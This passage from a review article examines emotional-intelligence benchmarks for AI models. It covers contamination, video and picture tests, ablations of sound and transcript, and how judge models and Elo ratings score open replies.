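Many of the clips are also very short. Guo and colleagues removed MELD clips shorter than a second, many of which contained only a "yes" or "okay". They argue that splitting conversations into separate sentences hides how frustration builds into rage.

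Test items may also appear in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. All these datasets are public, and most have been for years. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used only the test portions to prevent contamination, which works as long as developers don't train on them. But a model can still learn a dataset's style and its annotators' habits from the training portion. Wu and colleagues describe how researchers now routinely turn those training portions into material for language models. R1-Omni, for example, was trained on clips from DFEW and MAFW, two of MME-Emotion's sources. With half a billion parameters, it beat GPT-4o on emotion in the wild, 34.3% to 26.8%, but scored only 5.1% on fine-grained emotion, where GPT-4o scored 31.8%.

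AffectGPT, another model specialised in emotion, also performed unevenly on EmoBench-M. It scored over 70% on the opinion videos from CMU-MOSI and on both CH-SIMS tasks, which Hu and colleagues attribute to those tasks' similarity to its training data. On the humour task, which has two options, it scored 18.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A score that low must come from unusable answers or systematic errors.

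EmoBench-M tests sarcasm with 500 of MUStARD's 690 clips. A developer who trained a model on 80% of MUStARD, or 552 clips, would have included at least 362 of the test clips. There is no evidence that training on test clips explains Gemini 3.0 Pro's good result, but nobody outside Google can rule it out.

Reusing source material also makes benchmarks less independent than they look. In the table of evaluation benchmarks that Wu and colleagues compiled, five draw on MELD and a sixth takes its dialogues from *Friends*. Two others, EMER and OV-MERD, each consist of 332 clips from the same source. Good scores on several of these benchmarks are therefore partly one result counted several times.

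### Fresh material in 2026

Some benchmarks published in 2026 still use older footage but pair it with new questions. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) has 12,314 questions on 2,524 videos and separates the emotion a person in the video expresses from the emotion the video evokes in a viewer, a distinction that tends to be unclear in older labels. For example, a villain's glee may frighten the audience, so the right answer depends on whose feeling the question is about.

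Guo and colleagues added footage that earlier emotion datasets had not labelled. They took 50 monologues, about two hours in all, from films and television dramas such as *The Legend of 1900*. Three annotators met to agree on where each emotional phase began and ended, and found 401 turning points, about eight per monologue. Using monologues addresses the problem of short clips, but the speakers are still actors, and the annotators again kept only the cases they were confident about.

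*HumDial-EIBench* (2026), by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, uses new voice recordings to test models that listen to speech. It has 1,077 samples in Chinese and English. A language model wrote the scripts, and 52 speakers acted them out with pauses, sighs and hesitations. Most of the recordings were made for a competition described in *The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (2026), which calls the speakers professional actors. In one task, the model follows how a speaker's mood changes over three to five turns. In another, it works out an unstated cause of the speaker's distress, such as months of overtime. The wrong options in that task mention things the speaker said that aren't what upset them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on both tasks, scoring 88.0% on the first and 79.7% on the second.

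For another task, the speakers recorded single sentences twice, once in a tone that fitted the words and once in a tone that contradicted them. Qwen2.5-Omni got 88% of the Chinese sentences right when the tone matched the words and 22% when it contradicted them, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Old datasets rarely allow this comparison because they rarely include the same sentence recorded both ways.

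Scripted recordings solve the problem of old labels in a different way, because the script sets the emotion and annotators don't have to vote on it. But the accuracy of the answer key then depends on how well the performance conveys that emotion. Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe quality checks for noise and mispronunciation, but not for whether listeners hear the scripted emotion.

*EmoS* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different paper from the one by Guo and colleagues, uses mostly artificially generated speech. Its benchmark, EmoSBench, has about 4,000 samples and covers all four branches of Mayer and Salovey's model, including the neglected one, using emotions to aid thought. In one task for that branch, a user agrees to a plan in a hesitant voice, and a good reply invites them to think again instead of just agreeing. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the users' lines and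 four replies to each, from useless to excellent, and the model being tested has to rate a reply from 1 to 4. GPT-4o-Audio was right 52.6% of the time. The grades originally came from another language model, though five experts chose which samples to keep, partly by how well annotators agreed on them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also collected 531 evaluation pairs from YouTube conversations, to see whether results on synthetic speech carry over to people talking in uncontrolled conditions. Four experts scored each pair, and the team kept a pair only if at least three experts gave it the same score.

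## Comparing text-only, text-image and video tests

Text, image and video tests can all end in the same question about what someone feels, but they require different amounts of work from the model. A written scenario already describes faces and voices, so the model reads about an emotion instead of perceiving it. With a recording of a man whose voice shakes, the model has to detect the tremor itself, and may miss it or rely on something easier, such as a transcript.

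The table compares the three kinds of test as builders have mostly made them.

| | Text only | Text and image | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A written scenario or conversation | A still picture with a question, and often a caption or post | Frames from a clip, the soundtrack if the model accepts sound, and often a transcript |
| Perceiving emotions | Signs that the text describes, or the wording of a message | Faces, posture and setting at one moment | Faces and voices as they change |
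| Using emotions to aid thought | Possible, rarely tested | Possible, rarely tested | Possible, rarely tested |
| Understanding emotions | Causes, mixed feelings, false beliefs | How a picture is likely to affect people | Intentions, sarcasm and causes, as far as a short clip shows them |
| Managing emotions | Choosing or writing a reply | Possible, rarely tested | Replies in a few recent speech tests |
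| Usual answer | One option, a set of ratings or a written reply | One option or a rating | One label from a list |
| Shortcuts | Linking events with their usual emotions; ruling out options | Reading the post and ignoring the picture | Reading the transcript and ignoring face and voice; guessing the commonest label |

### Tests with still pictures

The simplest picture tests come from psychology. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave three models the STEU, the text test of what people feel and why, and the SEE-48, which tests recognition of six emotions from pictures of eyes. The table shows the percentage each model got right, with SEE-48 scores averaged over the six emotions.

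| Model | STEU (text) | SEE-48 (eyes) | Happy eyes | Angry eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80 | 83 | 94 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 | 40 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71 | 47 | 6 | 81 |

The models' scores differed by up to nine points on the text test and up to 43 on the eyes test, so a good text score didn't guarantee a good picture score. But the two tests also cover different branches of emotional intelligence, understanding and perceiving, and people's scores on those branches are only moderately related too. The SEE-48 has only about eight pictures per emotion, so one picture changes a score in the last two columns by 12 or 13 points.

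Other picture tests pair an image with text. *MOSABench* (Song, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 tweets that each name several people or things and come with a picture of them. The model labels the sentiment of two of these targets as negative, neutral or positive. It earns 3 points for a tweet if both labels are right, 1 if one is right and 0 if neither is. A model that gets two of four labels right across two tweets therefore earns 3 points if both correct labels are in the same tweet, but only 2 if they are in different tweets.

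The small open model mPLUG-Owl had an F1 score of 73.2, compared with 68.6 for ERNIE Bot and 48.1 for GPT-4o. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Most models did worse when the people in the picture stood far apart. ERNIE Bot, for example, scored 69.8 when they overlapped and 63.3 when they were far apart. Song and colleagues conclude that distance makes the task harder, which may be true, but only 12% of the tweets are in the "far" group. The software also measured the distance between the two people it detected most confidently, who may not be the two targets.

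They don't report how well any model does with the text alone, and one of their examples suggests the text can be enough. The targets are the Midwest and the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The model's explanation, which never mentions the picture, is that a travel advisory is bad news for the Midwest and that the FAA is merely issuing it. Both of the model's answers match the key.

The questions are also ambiguous. "Please confirm the sentiment of X" could refer to what X feels or to the attitude towards X expressed in the tweet. If X is a politician who is smiling in the photo attached to an angry tweet about them, "positive" is right on the first reading and "negative" on the second.

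### The emotion a picture shows and the emotion it causes

A photo of a snarling man shows anger but may cause fear. *EEmo-Bench* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether models can predict the emotion a picture causes. Its 1,960 pictures came from searching Flickr for six emotions and "neutral". Flickr's labels mixed up the emotions pictures show with those they cause, so for each picture, 15 people ranked up to three emotions they felt. They also rated their feelings from 1 to 9 for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control they felt).

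The answer key therefore comes from the people who had the feelings, as in target scoring. But each rating in the key is the average of the middle nine of 15 answers, so the model has to predict how a typical viewer felt. Gao and colleagues call the viewers' agreement acceptable, but they measured it after leaving out the other six answers.

GPT-4o did best on the questions about the pictures, answering 65.3% correctly, compared with 41.8% for random guessing. Eight smaller open models gave the numerical ratings, which correlated with people's ratings at about 0.77 for valence and 0.46 for arousal. The correlation for dominance was negative for seven of the eight models, and was −0.50 for one of them.

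A model with no information about dominance would have a correlation near zero, so −0.50 suggests that the model detected dominance but rated it for the wrong person. A fierce character looks powerful but makes the viewer feel powerless, and Gao and colleagues plausibly suggest that the models rated the character. A direct test would be to show the same model one picture, ask how powerful the character looks and how powerful the viewer would feel, and compare the answers.

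A picture can test different branches of emotional intelligence, depending on whether the question is about the emotion it shows or the emotion it evokes. Recognising anger in a face is perceiving, while predicting that the face will frighten people is closer to understanding. The original MSCEIT makes this distinction less clear, because its perceiving tasks include landscapes and abstract art, which have no feelings to express.

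### Why comparing different models proves little

EmoBench-M, the video benchmark with thirteen tasks, compares models that receive sound with GPT-5.2, which received none but still came second overall. On acted speech, where the prompt contains no transcript, GPT-5.2 got 59.4% right. Qwen2-Audio, a model with 7 billion parameters that takes audio but not visual input, got 71.7%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which takes both, got 72.1%. Access to the voice may explain the gap of about 12 points, but the scores come from different models, so they don't isolate the effect of sound.

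Other results from Hu and colleagues don't fit that conclusion. Gemini 3.0 Flash also received the sound and scored 59.6%, about the same as GPT-5.2. Qwen2.5-Omni, from the same family as Qwen2-Audio and with the same number of parameters, received both sound and picture but scored only 40.8%. On songs, GPT-5.2 scored 65.8% from the faces, and Qwen2-Audio scored the same from the voices. The models also differ in size, design and training data, and Qwen2-Audio may simply have been trained on more acted speech.

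The results of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues on MME-Emotion are just as hard to interpret. Qwen2-Audio named 34.1% of emotions correctly, the picture model Qwen2.5-VL 7B 28.4%, and Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes both sound and pictures, 17.4%. The team suggests that models with both inputs are bad at combining clues from them. But HumanOmni, which also takes both, scored 36.0%, more than either single-input model. The team also describes a clip in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, running without sound, missed fear that was obvious from the voice. The clip shows what a silent test can miss, but not how often this happens.

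Under the heading "modality contribution", *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) reports scores of 54.8% for text, 55.6% for video and 47.2% for sound. It used Gemma2-9B for text, Qwen2-Audio for sound and five other models for video, so the low score for sound could mean that voices convey less about emotion or that Qwen2-Audio is a weaker model.

### The same model with and without sound and picture

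A fairer comparison, called an ablation, keeps the model and clips the same and changes only the inputs. *When Audio and Video Mislead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open models, using 2,610 lines from the MELD dataset, which comes from *Friends*, and 7,380 lines from the IEMOCAP dataset, which consists of conversations between pairs of actors. The models always received the transcript of the line and up to ten earlier lines. The researchers then added the sound, the picture or both, and in a last condition they added sound and picture from an unrelated conversation. The table gives the percentage of emotions each model named correctly.

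| Dataset and model | Transcript only | With sound | With picture | With both | With unrelated sound and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD, Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.9 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 62.8 | 58.2 |
| MELD, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 36.6 | 40.7 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 33.0 |
| MELD, MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 | 41.9 | 44.5 | 41.6 |
| IEMOCAP, Qwen2.5-Omni | 49.8 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 45.4 |
| IEMOCAP, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 43.0 |
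| IEMOCAP, MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 45.1 | 48.6 | 46.0 | 47.8 | 46.0 |

The models got most of their marks from the transcript. Sound raised accuracy in every row, but by only 0.3 to 4.1 points, and two of the six gains could be due to chance. The picture raised accuracy in two rows and lowered it in four. In five of the six rows, the model did better with sound alone than with sound and picture together.

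The models reacted strongly to sound and picture but gained little from them. Replacing the correct sound and picture with unrelated ones changed 19% of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers on MELD and 42% of Baichuan's. In five of the six rows, the model did worse with the unrelated sound and picture than with the transcript alone. But the unrelated soundtrack also contained different words, so Kim and colleagues can't say how much of the harm came from the tone of voice.

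MELD's labels are often doubtful, so it is not an ideal test of whether sound helps. Baichuan also scores so low on it that always answering "neutral", the most common label, would probably do better. On IEMOCAP, where the scores are more informative, sound improved all three models' results by 1.6 to 4.1 points.

Sound seems to help more when the model has no transcript. *HumanSense* (2025) reports that adding the soundtrack to silent video clearly improved Qwen2.5-Omni's judgements of people's rapport and relationships, and that a transcript then added little. In *What Does the Model See?* (2026), three models' sarcasm scores fell by 0.07, 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the researchers removed the soundtrack and kept the frames. In these experiments the soundtrack carried the words as well as the tone, so the words may account for much of the benefit. To measure what the voice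 itself adds, researchers have to give the model the words in both conditions, as Kim and colleagues did.

### When the words mislead

In most clips, the words agree with the face and the voice. The Chinese datasets CH-SIMS and CH-SIMS v2 have separate human labels for what the words, the voice and the face convey on their own. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder?*, used them to count the test clips in which the words clearly suggest the wrong sentiment and the face or voice clearly suggests the right one. There were 31 out of 457 in the first dataset and 73 out of 1,034 in the second, or about 7% in each. A model that reads well but never looks or listens loses few marks on such a test. (EmoBench-M's task from CH-SIMS also has 457 clips, which suggests that it uses this whole test set and that its filter removed nothing.)

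To study the exceptions, Wang, Xiao and colleagues drew on seven datasets to assemble 620 clips whose words are misleading. In one, a speaker says sarcastically that "there's no place I would rather be than here". In another, a beaming child announces that grandpa has come to scold her father. The team kept a clip only if at least three of four text-only language models misread its transcript. Three people then judged the transcript, the silent video and the full clip, in that order, and the clip stayed only if most of them misread the transcript but got the full clip right.

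The models only had to classify the speaker's sentiment as positive or negative, so guessing would get 50%. Without special training, none got more than 32.7% right. Three models that process video but not audio were tested on the silent video with and without a transcript. Adding the transcript lowered their accuracy by 46, 48 and 53 percentage points. They had often classified the sentiment correctly from the face, but switched to the wrong answer when the transcript was included.

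These figures describe clips chosen because language models misjudged their transcripts, so they don't show how often a model would make this mistake in ordinary use. A high score on these clips can also mislead. Qwen2.5-7B, given only the transcripts, got 5.5% right, but reversing all its answers would get 94.4% right without any sound or picture. Its low score is partly a product of the selection, because it helped choose the clips. To detect answer reversal, the team added 280 clips in which the words are right and the face or a gesture is misleading. The reversed answers got 0.7% of those right. A model that weighs words against faces and voices should do well on both sets, and a benchmark with only sarcastic clips can't test whether a model does this.

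The team found the same weakness in a model it had trained on sentiment data. Across four datasets, the model got 90–98% of clips right when words, face and voice agreed, but only 17–59% when the words were misleading. Without the transcript, it got 63–87% of the misleading clips right. Some of these percentages are based on as few as 20 clips, but all four datasets showed the same pattern. This pattern is also consistent with Qwen2.5-Omni's poor results on the mismatched sentences in HumDial-EIBench.

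All the models in these ablations are fairly small and open. Gemini 3.0 Pro did well on EmoBench-M's sarcasm clips, so it may combine words and voices much better than they do. But its prompt included the transcript, and Hu and colleagues didn't test it on the transcript alone. That test would take few resources, and any video benchmark that supplies the words should include it.

### The case for text tests

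Gao and colleagues object that a model can find the emotion in a text from keywords and descriptions, so its score doesn't show how well it would read an image. Hu and colleagues want tests for robots and other systems that deal with people face to face, where expressions and voices change from moment to moment. Both groups are right about the uses they have in mind, but text tests have advantages that are hard to reproduce with video.

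Text is quick to write and easy to control. In EmoBench's story about Susan's job offer, adding one sentence saying that Susan phoned her mother beforehand would change the right answer and nothing else. To make the same change in a video, a film-maker would have to shoot the scene twice, and the actors' faces would differ between takes. This makes text well suited to testing whether a model understands why people feel what they feel, since the causes are often beliefs and memories that a camera can't record.

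Text tests also involve fewer technical choices. Prompt wording can change their results, but video tests also require choices about how to sample frames and where to place the recording in the prompt. In the experiments by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, some models received 16 still frames from each clip and another received one frame per second, so a brief expression could fall between frames. *What Does the Model See?* reports that Gemma 4 12B's score for analysing the sound of news clips rose from 0.69 to 0.76 when the researchers put the recording after the instructions instead of before them.

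Text-only tests also resemble how people use most chatbots, since they type to them. If a user writes "fine, do what you want", the model has to work out the user's mood from the words alone, as would a friend who got the same message. That is a form of emotion perception, but not every text test covers it. FACET's items on hidden emotions come close, because the model has to detect the resentment in what Mary says to her husband. Scenarios that report a sigh or a reddening face don't test this skill, because few users describe their own faces to a chatbot.

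## Scoring open replies with judge models

A model that can pick the best of four replies to a grieving friend may still write a clumsy one of its own. Many newer benchmarks therefore require models to write replies, often over several turns of conversation. Nobody can list every good reply in advance, so builders usually have another language model, called a judge model, grade the replies.

Longer conversations also expose mistakes that a single question can't. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* mentions how a chatbot's behaviour drifts over many turns and whether it can recover after misreading someone. To get enough conversations, builders often have another model play the user. In *EMPATH*, Chacón Sartori (2026) has one model play people seeking help, based on 140 starting instructions and 34 personas. A judge model then reads each transcript and scores it on 19 metrics, some about how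 the chatbot handled a crisis.

### Rubrics and comparisons in EQ-Bench 3

In the first two versions of EQ-Bench, models rated the emotions of characters in a dialogue. In EQ-Bench 3, from 2025, they take part in the dialogue themselves. According to LLM Stats, a directory of benchmark results, it has 45 role-play scenarios, most of which consist of pre-written prompts over three turns. In those scenarios, the other character can't react to what the model has just said. The situations include parenting, conflict in a relationship and tension at work. Before each reply, the model has to state what it and the other people think and feel. In some tasks, it analyses a transcript of other people's conversation instead.

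EQ-Bench's software can grade the results in two ways. With a rubric, the judge scores one transcript on several criteria, and the software converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. This costs about $1.50 per run and works even with only one model. With pairwise comparison, the judge rates which of two models' transcripts of the same scenario is better on each criterion, and by how much. This costs $10 to $20 but separates the best models much more clearly, probably because a judge that would give two good replies the same mark can often still choose between them.

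The default judge for both methods is Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was already old by late 2026. It compares transcripts on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, social dexterity and whether the reply validates or challenges the other person as the scene requires. Because of the last criterion, a model can't win just by agreeing with everyone. The judge also rates traits such as warmth, moralising and how human a reply sounds, but EQ-Bench leaves these out of the ranking.

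EQ-Bench 4, from 2026, changes both the conversations and the judging. Models talk with simulated personas for 16 turns, and three judges grade them.

### One Elo update

Benchmark builders turn the wins and losses from pairwise comparisons into a ranking with Elo ratings, a system designed for chess. *EIBench* (2026) uses standard Elo, with people as judges. Each person plays a character in a scenario, such as an angry user, talks with two anonymous models side by side, and then picks the one that handled the scenario better. The team collected 4,416 comparisons across 15 models.

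Every model starts at 1500. Before a comparison between models A and B, the system calculates how likely A is to win from their ratings, R_A and R_B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Suppose A has reached 1600 and B is still at 1500. E is then 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

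| | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1600 | 1500 |
| After a win for A | 1611.5 | 1488.5 |
| After a win for B | 1579.5 | 1520.5 |

A model gains little by beating a weaker one and loses more if it is beaten, so ratings settle where gains and losses balance. Each update starts from the current ratings, so the order of the comparisons affects the result. EIBench therefore shuffled the comparisons 50 times, calculated the ratings each time and took the average. Other benchmarks use the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the comparisons at once, or TrueSkill, which tracks how uncertain each rating is. EQ-Bench uses Bradley-Terry according to its website, but TrueSkill according to its software documentation.

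An Elo rating only compares a model with the others in the same pool, so a model with a high rating may still be bad at comforting people if the others are worse.

### How Lv and colleagues built and judged FACET

FACET uses answer keys for its perception and cognition tasks, and Elo ratings for the single replies that models write in its five interaction tasks. Language models drafted most of its 480 items, which Lv and colleagues call "expert-crafted". Experts designed templates, OpenAI's o3 wrote a first set of items, and the experts rewrote them. Claude Sonnet 4 then used 228 of the rewritten items as examples to produce more than 800 candidates, which the experts filtered and revised. The experts were five psychologists and two licensed psychotherapists, so the items got more professional scrutiny than those of most benchmarks.

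Gemini 2.5 Pro judges the interaction tasks and is also one of the nine models tested. It compares two anonymous replies, in both orders, and gives the winner between one and five plus signs. A win with more plus signs moves the ratings further. The instructions define two plus signs as a moderate advantage but then give "A++" as an example of a slight one.

To choose the judge, the team compared seven candidates with three psychological experts on 75 questions. GPT-5 agreed with the experts most closely overall, with a kappa of 0.665, compared with 0.641 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team preferred Gemini because its agreement was steadier across the five tasks and it was much better at judging whether a reply sounds natural (0.570, against 0.429 for GPT-5 and less for the others). On each of the other four tasks, at least four candidates matched or exceeded Gemini's agreement with the experts.

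### GPT-5 and Kimi K2 swap places

The table shows each model's accuracy on the tasks with answer keys and its overall Elo rating for interaction.

| Model | Accuracy, Chinese (%) | Accuracy, English (%) | Elo, Chinese | Elo, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3 | 57.4 | 1088 | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0 | 53.8 | 825 | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6 | 53.4 | 994 | 1079 |
| Grok 4 | 57.5 | 47.1 | 975 | 1089 |
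| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 | 44.0 | 1054 | 1164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2 | 49.7 | 1252 | 1080 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8 | 46.9 | 1214 | 1263 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.1 | 39.8 | 996 | 891 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7 | 43.7 | 997 | 1150 |

GPT-5 ranked second on accuracy in both languages, but last in Chinese conversation and second to last in English conversation. Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, ranked seventh on accuracy in Chinese and sixth in English, but second in Chinese conversation and first in English conversation. In the judge's head-to-head comparisons of the two, GPT-5 won 11.5% in Chinese and 1.4% in English.

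Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional intelligence in language models is fragmented, and that recognising emotions doesn't reliably lead to good replies. The nine models' rankings by accuracy and by Elo correlate at about −0.3 in each language. With only nine models, this can't be distinguished from no relationship, but it isn't the strong positive correlation that a single underlying ability would produce.

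Gaps between FACET's ratings don't translate into chances of winning as gaps between ordinary Elo ratings do, because FACET's ratings come from TrueSkill and give extra weight to decisive wins. In Chinese, Doubao is rated 427 points above GPT-5. Under the standard Elo formula, GPT-5 should win about 8% of comparisons between them, but it won 34.7% of those that had a winner.

Among the tasks with answer keys, recognising hidden emotions was hard for every model. In Chinese, GPT-5 scored 66.9% on openly expressed emotions and 57.6% on hidden ones. In English, no model got more than 38.3% of the hidden ones right. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying what is wrong with it, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models chose "grievance", but the correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues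 think that models mistake restrained resistance for hurt. They may be right, but the list of 62 emotions also includes resentment, annoyance and irritability, and a close answer scores nothing. Some of the difficulty probably comes from choosing between labels that many people would use interchangeably.

The models differed most in recognising crises. In Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the right level of suicide risk in 77.2% of cases, GPT-5 in 72.8% and GLM-4.5 in 33.9%. Random guessing among the five levels would get 20%. The task has only 60 cases, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, but the gap between the best and worst models is far larger. Most models erred towards caution, and several overrated the risk for someone who was stressed about work but looking forward to a holiday. Overestimating risk is safer than missing it, though a chatbot that treats ordinary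 complaints as emergencies may drive people away.

In one interaction scenario, a woman prepares a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he recently reminded a colleague about his wife's birthday. Doubao's reply pointed out that contrast and asked how she had felt while forcing a smile. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then gave her communication frameworks and a list of options. Lv and colleagues also found that models that relied on stock phrases, such as "I understand how you feel", got lower ratings, as did models that wrote longer replies with more bullet points.

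### Ability, habit or the judge's taste

GPT-5's low ratings could mean that it can't comfort people well, that it can but doesn't by default, or that the judge model gives its style low scores. Its results on the individual tasks help distinguish these explanations.

| Interaction task | GPT-5, Chinese | GPT-5, English | Kimi K2, Chinese | Kimi K2, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the user's tone | 758 | 653 | 1051 | 1004 |
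| Conveying understanding | 831 | 801 | 1306 | 1261 |
| Helping to explore a feeling | 903 | 1116 | 1306 | 1227 |
| Helping to cope | 870 | 1474 | 1312 | 1602 |
| Sounding natural | 704 | 604 | 1245 | 1339 |

In English, GPT-5 ranked second to Kimi K2 at helping people cope, but last at matching their tone and sounding natural. That looks more like a problem of style than a general inability to help. In Chinese, though, it ranked last or second to last on all five tasks, so style may not be the whole explanation.

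The judge's instructions also penalise GPT-5's way of writing. The judge must reduce the winning margin of a reply of 300 to 480 words and penalise longer ones severely. For naturalness, it must mark down structured phrasing such as "First, second", more than three suggestions and sentences of more than 35 words. These preferences came from the psychologists who wrote the criteria. They are reasonable, because someone in distress may not want to read a long list, but no users rated the replies. Lv and colleagues still write that "users perceive" repeated phrases as inauthentic. EQ-Bench 3 treats sounding human as a matter of style and doesn't count it, while FACET makes it one of five rated tasks. The two benchmarks could therefore rank the same replies differently without either judge making a mistake.

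*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), by Huang, Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind EmotionBench), provides more direct evidence. Judge models scored 49 models on emotional-support conversations across nine dimensions, including "advice restraint", or knowing when not to give advice. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on advice restraint than its predecessor GPT-4.1, while its average over all the dimensions was only 0.32 lower. When the team instructed GPT-5 to listen and not to solve the problem, its advice-restraint score rose by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level, which led them to conclude that the ability had been suppressed rather than lost.

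Psychologists would say that multiple-choice questions measure maximal performance, while an open reply written without special instructions is closer to typical performance. The two often differ in people too, so a gap between them in models doesn't prove that emotional intelligence consists of separate abilities. It would be worth rerunning FACET with an instruction to reply briefly and without lists. If GPT-5 rose to near the top, its low rating would mostly reflect its habits rather than its ability.

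Models' habits still matter to users because people who are upset rarely tell a chatbot how to comfort them, and noticing that someone wants a listener is part of managing emotions. FACET's ratings are therefore useful evidence of how the models behave by default, if one accepts its judge's standards. AttuneBench's *Evaluating Emotional Intelligence in LLMs* found a similar split. It reports that Qwen did best on measures covering the whole conversation, but that a judge scored Qwen's own replies lowest, nine points below the next-lowest model's.

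### Do judge models rank replies as people do?

The best-known evidence for judge models in this field is *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 20 language models expanded scenarios from EmoBench into 100 first-person dilemmas. All 20 models replied to every dilemma, then all 20 judged the replies by comparing each with one from a fixed reference model. The team also recruited 102 people, who made 1,343 comparisons of replies from nine of the models. The council of judges and the people broadly agreed on which models were best and worst, and the council's ranking was closer to the people's than any single judge's was.

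Agreement on individual replies was much lower. Two people agreed with each other 51.9% of the time. The council agreed with people 52% to 54% of the time, depending on how the team combined its votes, and GPT-4o alone agreed with them 51.4% of the time. If agreement means preferring the same one of two replies, guessing would give about 50%.

These results are compatible. If 60% of people prefer one reply and 40% prefer the other, two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), but a poll of hundreds of people would still identify the more popular reply. So a ranking can be stable even when each vote is close to a coin toss. But in this example, even a judge model that always picked the more popular reply would disagree with 40% of users. A benchmark that reports only the winner hides this disagreement, much as EmoBench's single answer key hides its annotators'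 split votes.

People's preferences also depend on how much of a conversation they see. RP-Bench, a community benchmark for role-play, collected 434 votes from 116 people on complete 12-turn dialogues. The resulting ranking of 20 models had a correlation of 0.495 with judge models' scores for long dialogues, but −0.13 with a ranking based on single messages. Role-play differs from emotional support, but this result is a reason to be careful with FACET, which rates single replies and so may favor a warm style that becomes tiresome by the tenth turn.

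### Length, order and family

The council's judges had nearly the opposite preferences to FACET's. In the 1,000 explanations that Zhao and colleagues analysed, the judges most often praised replies for being actionable, clear and well structured. They also marked down short replies, whereas FACET's could mark down long ones. The prompt suggested a limit of 250 words, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which averaged 115, came last with a score of 11.6. Its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, averaged 228 words and came fourth with 50.6. The effect of length was no longer significant once the team excluded the models that wrote far less than the limit.

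Judges can also favour a reply because of whether it comes first or second. Zhao and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and counted how often a judge preferred the same reply both times. The average was 49.2%, about what a coin toss would achieve. Claude 3 Opus was consistent 74.6% of the time and Qwen 1.5 32B only 23.5%, so Qwen usually chose by position. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Builders can easily correct for the bias by running each comparison twice and treating contradictory verdicts as ties, as this team did.

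Judges' bias towards their own replies is harder to fix. Of the 20 judges, 12 gave themselves a higher score than the council did. Excluding those votes barely changed the ranking, because each judge had only one vote in 20, but a benchmark with a single judge lacks that protection. In a sample run in EQ-Bench's documentation, Mistral Medium 3 judges a contest between itself and Mistral Large, and wins by 1273 to 1127. It may well be the better model, but this contest is weak evidence of that.

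Hiding the models' names, as Lv and colleagues did, doesn't remove this bias if a judge can recognise or simply prefers its own style. But FACET shows little sign of the bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own replies third in Chinese and seventh in English, and put its English replies on coping last. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) describes a stricter safeguard, in which the simulated user, the tested model and the judge must all come from different model families. The EQ-Bench project has published a test of judges that lists each one's bias towards itself and its family, though the test uses creative writing, not emotional conversations.

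The choice of judge can change scores more than the choice of model. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new training method against MICA, the method for emotional support that Zhang, Sun and colleagues developed. On an index of empathy over whole conversations, it reports these scores:

| Judge | New method | MICA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.8 | 52.1 |
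| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.4 | 25.4 |

All three judges put the new method ahead, but scores from different judges are not comparable. If one team had scored the new method with GPT-5.5 and another had scored MICA with DeepSeek, MICA would have looked better. A company may also retire a judge at any time, and Bavaresco, Hanna and colleagues (2025) raise concerns about reproducing results that depend on proprietary models. They assembled JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets with human annotations, so that others can check whether a judge model is fit to replace people.

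### Why agreement among judges is not enough

Huang, Liu and colleagues argue that human judgement is the wrong standard for this kind of conversation. They put the correlation between human raters at about 0.45, while a panel of five judge models from different families reached 0.84. They propose trusting a panel if its judges agree, other judges reproduce its findings, and it ranks older and newer models in the expected order.

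Most of the difference between 0.84 and 0.45 comes from comparing the average of five judge models with individual people. Averaging cancels out some of each rater's quirks. Under the standard Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five people whose ratings correlate at 0.45 would have a reliability of 5 × 0.45 / (1 + 4 × 0.45), or 0.80. Individually, the judge models reached 0.47 to 0.63, so they do seem somewhat more consistent than people.

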